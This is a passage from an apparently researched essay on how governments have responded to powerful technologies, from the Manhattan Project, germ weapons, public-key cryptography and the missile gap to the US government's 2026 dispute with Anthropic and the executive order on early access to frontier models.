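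Flerov's famous letter was probably one of several influences on Stalin's order of 28 September 1942, which set up a small research project. Holloway traces the order to intelligence about German work and to advice from the physicist Abram Ioffe. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, emphasise intelligence about the British and American programmes. The project remained small, and in 1944 its scientific head, Kurchatov, was still writing to Beria about the lack of support. In May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more people, although they already had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

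Hiroshima led Stalin to expand the Soviet bomb project. Two weeks after the bombing, he made it the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them uranium miners in Eastern Europe. Stalin had known about the American project for years, and Holloway attributes his shock to the bomb's destructive power and the Americans' willingness to use it.

### After the German threat disappeared

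By then the Americans had lost their original reason for hurrying. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. But Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a revisionist compilation, reproduces a letter showing that some members of the team were still deeply worried in mid-March 1945.

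Goudsmit recalled in his book *Alsos* (1947) telling an officer how wonderful it was that the Americans would not need to use their bomb. The officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he had joined only to deter Hitler and resigned once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most wanted to see whether their calculations were right, others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat was writing forty years later and explaining his own choice as well as theirs.

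Work on the bomb did not slow in the winter of 1944–45 or stop when Germany surrendered in May, and Los Alamos hurried to test a bomb by July. This suggests that fear of Germany was not the only motive. One explanation is institutional momentum, since officials who had spent so much had a reason to finish whatever the enemy was doing. On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars and that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

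There is also evidence that leaders wanted a lasting advantage, and much of it predates the discovery in Strasbourg. In June 1944 the American and British governments set up a trust to buy up the world's uranium. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to continue their secret collaboration after Japan's defeat. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, the director, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The fear of Germany and the wish for advantage had therefore both been present for some time, so the second did not have to replace the first.

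These motives cannot be cleanly separated because the United States was still at war with Japan, and even a president with no interest in post-war power would have wanted a weapon that might end the war. In July 1945 Szilard, who had done much to start the project, organised a petition asking Truman to weigh the moral questions before using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves and other officers made every effort to keep the petition from reaching Truman.

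### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States conditionally offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. It reasoned that inspectors could never be sure what a national plant was doing, but that if no country could legally run such a plant, the existence of one would be a warning.

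Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and destroying all existing bombs within three months, with controls to be worked out separately. In December the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

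Both governments had sensible objections. The Americans feared that if they disarmed first, the Soviet Union could build a bomb in secret. The Soviets objected that the American plan would require them to open their mines and laboratories and abandon their own project while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. American allies would also have held a majority in the authority. During the talks, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll and invited Soviet observers.

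Later evidence suggests that better terms would probably not have been enough. Stalin had launched his crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and he told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he began his research sympathetic to Bohr's idea that being open with Stalin before the bomb was used might lead to cooperation, but came to doubt it. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam in July 1945, which might have reduced the mistrust. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments never discussed the substance of the problem.

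None of this shows that Washington would have kept its side of the bargain. Moscow refused, so Washington never had to hand over a plant or dismantle a bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than many Americans expected. The test was behind the Soviet schedule, since Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb.

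The General Advisory Committee, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, met at the end of October under Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but noted that reactors making tritium for the new bomb would make less plutonium for existing ones. Six of them wanted the United States never to build it, because its unlimited power could make it "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one, they argued, America's stock of atomic bombs would still be enough to retaliate. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, preferred conditional restraint and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, since outsiders would probably detect a test that broke it.

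Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that moral arguments would not restrain the Soviet government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for about seven minutes. As Gordon Arneson of the State Department later told it, the president asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Nobody in Washington knew what work the Soviet Union was actually doing on it.

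Soviet records have since filled in much of the other side:

| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Early theoretical studies | 1942 | 1945–46 |
| Government decisions to intensify work | January 1950 | June 1948 and February 1950 |
| First test of a large two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952, about 10 megatons | November 1955, about 1.6 megatons |

German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist, described in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) how information about the American program drove Soviet decisions. In March 1948 Fuchs passed on material about American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and within three months the Soviet government ordered more work, which brought the young Andrei Sakharov into the field. A further order followed less than four weeks after Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet effort was therefore partly a response to the United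 States, but it began before Truman's decision.

Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence that the Soviet Union would not have matched a unilateral American pause, but it does not settle whether such a pause would have been dangerous. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it would not have been. The Soviet test of August 1953 involved some fusion, but it yielded about 400 kilotons, less than a pure fission bomb the Americans had exploded the previous year. York thought the United States could have waited for that test and still built a large hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, with a large atomic arsenal in reserve.

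York judged with hindsight, but Truman could not know that the Soviet Union would not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955. American physicists did not yet know how to build one themselves. Their January 1950 design turned out not to work, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951. The proposal by Fermi and Rabi is the hardest to judge, because nobody put it to Moscow. Stalin might have refused to sign, but Washington would have learned something from a refusal, and asking would have taken a few months.

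### Comparisons with AI

In *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, compares Szilard with Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear planner who believed the Soviet Union led in missiles. He warns people working on AI that both men helped to speed up races against rivals who were barely competing. The warning applies well to 1944 but less well to 1939, when the German army was recruiting physicists and wrongly assuming that Germany was not competing could have given Hitler the bomb. It is most useful as a reason to keep checking on a rival after a programme has begun. Advocates of a "Manhattan Project" for AI conclude instead that a determined government can develop a technology before its rivals.

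In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They found that even radical schemes for control can win wide support when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that the support may be shallow or cynical. They also thought secrecy may have done harm, and that policymakers mostly muddled through without a grand strategy.

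AI differs from the atomic bomb in who owns the technology. In 1941 no company sold fission technology, so governments had to create the industry and controlled it from the start. Private firms lead in AI, and they already have customers, investors and products when a security agency approaches them. The agency can buy what it wants or put pressure on the seller, options that Groves did not have. A firm also has commercial reasons to announce a new capability and to conceal how it works, so its silence is harder to interpret than the absence of fission papers from the *Physical Review* was.

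AI also has far more general uses than nuclear technology. Acheson and Lilienthal's scheme depended on sorting nuclear activities into dangerous ones, which the authority would run, and safe ones, which countries could keep. The same AI model can repair software, attack it and write a company's letters, so there may be no separate category of dangerous AI to hand over. A country could give up atomic bombs with little harm to its economy, but if it gave up frontier models, almost every industry would lose useful tools.

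Even without these differences, the bomb would be a weak basis for a general rule, because the five governments that heard about fission at nearly the same time were not independent cases. Their physicists had trained together in places such as Cambridge and Copenhagen and read the same journals, and the governments were fighting or preparing to fight one another. Japan's army studied a bomb in 1940 and then waited six months before taking the next step, and Plokhy points out that it had no lobby of frightened or ambitious scientists, but Japan was under the pressure of the same war as the others. Historians therefore cannot tell how any of the five would have treated the news in peacetime.

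## Germ weapons, cryptography and the missile gap

Three other cases took place mostly in peacetime, under more varied conditions than the wartime bomb programmes. Governments developed germ weapons in their own laboratories. Academics reinvented a kind of cryptography that a spy agency had kept secret. American officials built missiles to catch up with a Soviet missile force that barely existed.

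### Whether a ban gave Japan the idea of germ warfare

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and germ weapons in war but not their development or possession. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who later ran Japan's germ weapons programme, supposedly concluded from the ban that such weapons must work. His Unit 731 went on to kill thousands of people in China. If the story is true, the treaty was an attention hazard, because the ban drew Ishii's attention to germ weapons.

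The evidence for the story is thin. TheCollector's *Unit 731* presents Ishii's inference as fact, but *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program* reports only that "it is said" to have happened. The dates do fit. According to *Shirō Ishii* on Kris Yotam's wiki, by 1927 he was urging Japan to start a programme, and in 1928 he left for a two-year tour of the West. But Ishii also told his superiors that germs would be cheaper than conventional forces, and an ambitious officer promoting an unproven weapon would have found the ban a useful argument whether or not it had convinced him.

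It was a poor argument in any case. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) traces the ban partly to work at the League of Nations on what future chemical and germ weapons might do. Armies had used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but nobody had shown that germs could win a battle, so the diplomats banned germ weapons as a precaution. Ishii got his laboratory in 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria, with the approval of senior army officers. Even if the treaty gave him the idea, it does not explain why the officers approved the laboratory.

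### A warning that reached al-Qaeda

A message from April 1999 is much better evidence of an attention hazard. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, sent it to the group's military chief to discuss a book on chemical and germ weapons, and a reporter later found it on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning how easy they were to make. He was writing privately to a colleague at the time of the decision and had no obvious reason to invent this. The next month the two men started a small weapons programme, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

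However, the Western warnings did not create al-Qaeda's wish for weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) describes this wish as a longstanding ambition, which Osama bin Laden called a religious duty. The warnings seem to have directed it towards particular weapons, as in Bostrom's example of the adversary who learns that viruses are more promising than explosives.

The case is also weak evidence of how states behave. Al-Qaeda had no cities to lose in retaliation and no rival group likely to respond with a programme of its own. A defence ministry has to consider both retaliation and rival programmes, and it usually has other powerful weapons already.

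### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent 25 years developing germ weapons. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that President Nixon ended the programme just as it succeeded. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons, whether they killed people or only made them ill, and in February 1970 he renounced toxins as well. The United States destroyed its whole stock over the next three years but continued research on defences.

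Nixon's government had ordinary military reasons for giving up germ weapons. Their effects were unpredictable because they depended on the weather and on how a disease spread, and they acted too slowly to stop an advancing army. The United States could already deter attackers with nuclear weapons, so germs added little. But they might give much poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Scientists who opposed the programme, such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to pioneer such a weapon and prove that it worked. Their argument is close to Bostrom's advice that a country with a large lead should advance slowly.

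Nixon also had political reasons to give up germ weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. By giving up germ weapons, he could answer some of this criticism without losing anything his generals badly wanted.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

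In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Soon afterwards it greatly enlarged its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From 1973 it built up a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, after a Biopreparat director had defected to Britain.

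Mistrust was one cause. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans were hiding the work better. In the 1960s, American double agents had fed Moscow false reports about US chemical weapons research, and the deception may have extended to germ weapons. Soviet leaders were inclined to see American restraint as a trick, as Sakharov had said of the hydrogen bomb.

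Soviet scientists also had something to gain, because Soviet biology had fallen far behind during the decades when the state suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that the new methods of genetic engineering had military uses, and laboratories then received money. German physicists had approached their army in 1939 for a similar reason.

The convention did little to restrain Moscow because it provided for no inspections. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so satellites could not show which kind the Soviets were running. An American president who broke the treaty risked exposure by Congress, the press or his own scientists, while Soviet leaders faced far less risk of exposure at home.

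The Soviet Union therefore had a unilateral advantage in germ weapons for nearly two decades, but it is hard to identify anything it gained from them. A state cannot openly deter or coerce anybody with a weapon it must deny owning. American restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to show restraint, but it did the United States no visible harm, largely because the country still had nuclear weapons.

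### An invention that GCHQ kept secret

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which an enemy might intercept. Public-key cryptography removes this problem. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key secret to decode it.

James Ellis of the British agency GCHQ worked out in 1970 that this was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, essentially the one that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, published in 1977. It works like this:

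1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, such as 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with another number, here 3.
2. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 again and gets a remainder of 4, which is the message.

The 7 is the secret key. Anybody who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work it out. But real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to split their product in a reasonable time.

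GCHQ told the NSA about the discovery but made little immediate use of it, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. This is some evidence against the prediction that security agencies seize on new capabilities, since GCHQ had invented this one itself, years ahead of everyone else. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

By then the secret had long been useless, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and the MIT method followed a year later. A competent programmer could reproduce the method from a short description, and doing so required no rare material like uranium and no factory that an agency could monitor.

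### How the NSA tried to control academic cryptography

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains the NSA's worry that academic research on cryptography might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not easily break, learn something that exposed American codes, or notice that their existing codes were weak. The last of these was an attention hazard, since a paper could deprive the NSA of a source of intelligence just by prompting a foreign government to check its equipment.

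In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The Stanford group's research was among the work at issue, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The institute held the symposium, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them, and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. So although the letter frightened people, it is poor evidence of NSA policy.

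Secrecy orders had clearer legal force. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office warned Davida that disclosing how it worked could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew the orders in June and October 1978.

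**Research money** gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, agreed in 1977 to let the NSA review proposals on cryptography, but it would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would probably do serious harm to national security. He suggested that they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The NSF paid for both projects anyway. Its grant to Adleman required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

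### The voluntary review of 1981

The most successful arrangement came from a group of nine, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered a compulsory system in which the NSA would see every paper on cryptography before publication. They rejected it, partly because none of them had sought access to classified evidence, so they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

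In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors would not have to follow the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

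By the time of Wallerstein's account, about 46 papers had gone through the system. The NSA objected to two and resolved both objections with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, particularly because journals were considering papers at the same time as its own reviewers.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to review. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work. The voluntary review of frontier models that the United States set up in 2026 also covers few developers. But the 1981 system worked smoothly mainly because it required so little, and it began four years after the most important method was published.

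Later attempts at control focused on products. In April 1993 the White House announced a scheme to put government-approved encryption into telephones, with the keys held in reserve for investigators (ACM, 1994). The scheme was again officially voluntary, and few people bought the phones. Export rules had more effect. During the 1990s they led American companies to sell foreign customers software with deliberately weak encryption, until the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. By then foreign programmers could build strong encryption from published methods.

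The NSA sought control, as predicted, but mainly to protect abilities it already had. The government used export law to delay the spread of strong encryption products for years, though it could not recall the ideas behind them.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik in October. In November the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Politicians were soon talking about a "missile gap".

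In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 missiles to an earlier scare about bombers. US Air Force analysts had assumed that a Moscow factory built its planes in batches of ten, and they predicted a fleet of 500. CIA economists then studied the planes' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 but none in between, which meant batches of five and about half as many planes as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force analysts dropped their bomber forecast, but they still believed that the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to destroy American bases. According to Kaplan, the Air Force in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

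A CIA history in the same collection compares the forecasts that the agencies completed around the start of 1960 with what the Soviet Union really had:

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. At that time the United States had 42 ICBMs, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and another 80 Polaris missiles on submarines.

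### Why the estimates were so high

American analysts had very little information. U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet test sites but only a small part of the territory where missiles might be hidden, so finding none proved little. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, exploited this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev replied that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

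The estimates also matched the interests of the people who made them. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200, and the CIA's director favoured 400. A former Air Force officer who worked for the maker of the Atlas missile told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, that the CIA was hiding Soviet tests. John F. Kennedy, another Democratic senator, then made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. British analysts used much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate ICBM estimates, which suggests that the American errors came from assumptions and interests as well as missing facts. The British did less well with shorter-range missiles, so they were not simply better analysts.

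On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August the first successful Corona satellite photographed more of the country than all 24 U-2 missions had. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet missile programme was largely a bluff. After satellites had covered more of the likely sites, the estimate of Soviet launchers fell that September to between 10 and 25.

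### Building after the gap had closed

Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States began or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking distant targets. The inflated estimates were only part of the reason. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a CIA talking paper, argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blamed the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space. The CIA was defending its own record, but the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, and even an accurate estimate would have alarmed Washington.

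Better information did not stop the build-up. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written at about the time of the new estimate, put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers. Yet it recommended that the United States increase its own ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The total included 1,000 Minuteman missiles, twice the planned number that Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* had reported early in 1961.

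McNamara was planning against the force he expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1964, which he put at 200 to 400 ICBMs. His plan would give the United States about 850 by then, as many as the Soviet Union would have under the Air Force's worst forecast. He wanted enough missiles to survive a Soviet attack and then strike military targets as well as cities. He was also resisting the Air Force and Navy, whose proposals came to 3,569 missiles. According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, he explained in 1967 that the government had been unsure of Soviet intentions and had built missiles to be safe.

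The memorandum rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because Moscow would probably find this intolerable and start an arms race. But Soviet planners could not be certain how many missiles the United States would need to disarm them, and they saw hundreds of new American missiles aimed at their much smaller force. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba, partly to reduce this disadvantage, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, but Khrushchev's bluff had helped to produce the American superiority to which he was responding.

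### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Did officials think the capability worthwhile? | Could they observe rivals? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Government laboratories | No, because they had nuclear weapons | Very poorly | Stopped |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Government laboratories and institutes | Yes | Poorly, and they distrusted what they saw | Expanded in secret |
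| Cryptography from 1976 | Universities and companies as well as spy agencies | Yes, and they wanted others to have less of it | They could read published research but not foreign agencies' secrets | Tried to control it, with limited success |
| American missiles, 1957–61 | The armed forces and their contractors | Yes | Poorly until 1961 | Built quickly and kept building |

Being able to observe a rival seems to have mattered less than one would expect from the security dilemma. The United States gave up germ weapons even though it could not check Soviet laboratories, and it kept adding missiles after satellites showed how few the Soviet Union had. Officials' views of how useful a weapon was fit the outcomes better. But this pattern rests on four cases that differ in many other ways, and officials who have decided to give up a weapon have a reason to call it useless.

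Knowledge outside government limited the NSA's control over cryptography, and companies now hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. But these companies depend on scarce chips and large data centres, which a government can find and regulate far more easily than a mathematical method. Intelligence agencies have an obvious use for AI that can break into networks, so, judging by these cases, they are unlikely to abandon it the way Nixon abandoned germ weapons.

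### Cases that leave little trace

All of these cases are famous because something dramatic happened. If an agency reads a warning and files it away as unimportant, historians have no programme to study and the agency often has no reason to declassify the file. GCHQ's neglect of public-key cryptography is known mainly because academics later made the invention famous.

This can badly distort the record. Suppose agencies receive 100 warnings about new capabilities and pursue 10 of them. If historians learn of 9 of the 10 pursuits but only 9 of the 90 warnings that led nowhere, half of the known cases will be pursuits, although the true rate is one in ten. Secrecy can also hide pursuits, as it hid Biopreparat for years, so the true rate could be higher than the record suggests. To estimate the true rate, a historian would need a list of all the warnings an agency received over some period,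 including the ones it ignored.

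## How the US government sought control of frontier models in 2026

The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 are more direct evidence than any of these older cases, because they concern frontier models. Lawsuits have also made public some emails and memos that a government would normally keep secret for decades.

### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.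 These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor block a prohibited use. The Pentagon had accepted the terms and had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that existing law had not been written with the surveillance AI makes possible in mind. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts.

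Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

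Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here".

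Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic replied that it had no objection to that use and could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

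### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. The administration then withdrew its labels and let agencies and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

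The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had to apply a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

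According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that motives do not matter under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and becoming a national security threat.

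On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, only the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect.

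### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and became the first to restrict who could use it. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the programme had 150 participants and explains that a general release would have helped attackers, because such models can find flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

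Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government bodies access. On 17 April, Amodei discussed working together on the model with senior White House officials. Seven weeks earlier, Trump had written that the government would never do business with Anthropic again. The White House budget office reportedly began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA was among the first agencies to use it.

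RUSI notes that some observers saw the restricted release as a publicity stunt, and it did advertise the model's power. But OpenAI had already limited a release in 2019, when it made GPT-2, an early language model, available in stages because it worried about disinformation.

### Executive Order 14409

The White House spent weeks preparing a response to Mythos. In May Trump rejected an earlier draft, which provided for 90 days of government access, hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". His AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said that a 30-day limit would let companies take part without delaying their models.

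Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a process with three parts:

- **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, develop the secret cyber tests together with the NSA. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
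- **Voluntary early access.** Besides offering the government up to 30 days with a model, a developer may ask beforehand whether the model is covered, and may help to choose the trusted partners that get it next.
- **No licensing power.** Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model.

The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a company could not refuse the label, although it could refuse to hand over a model.

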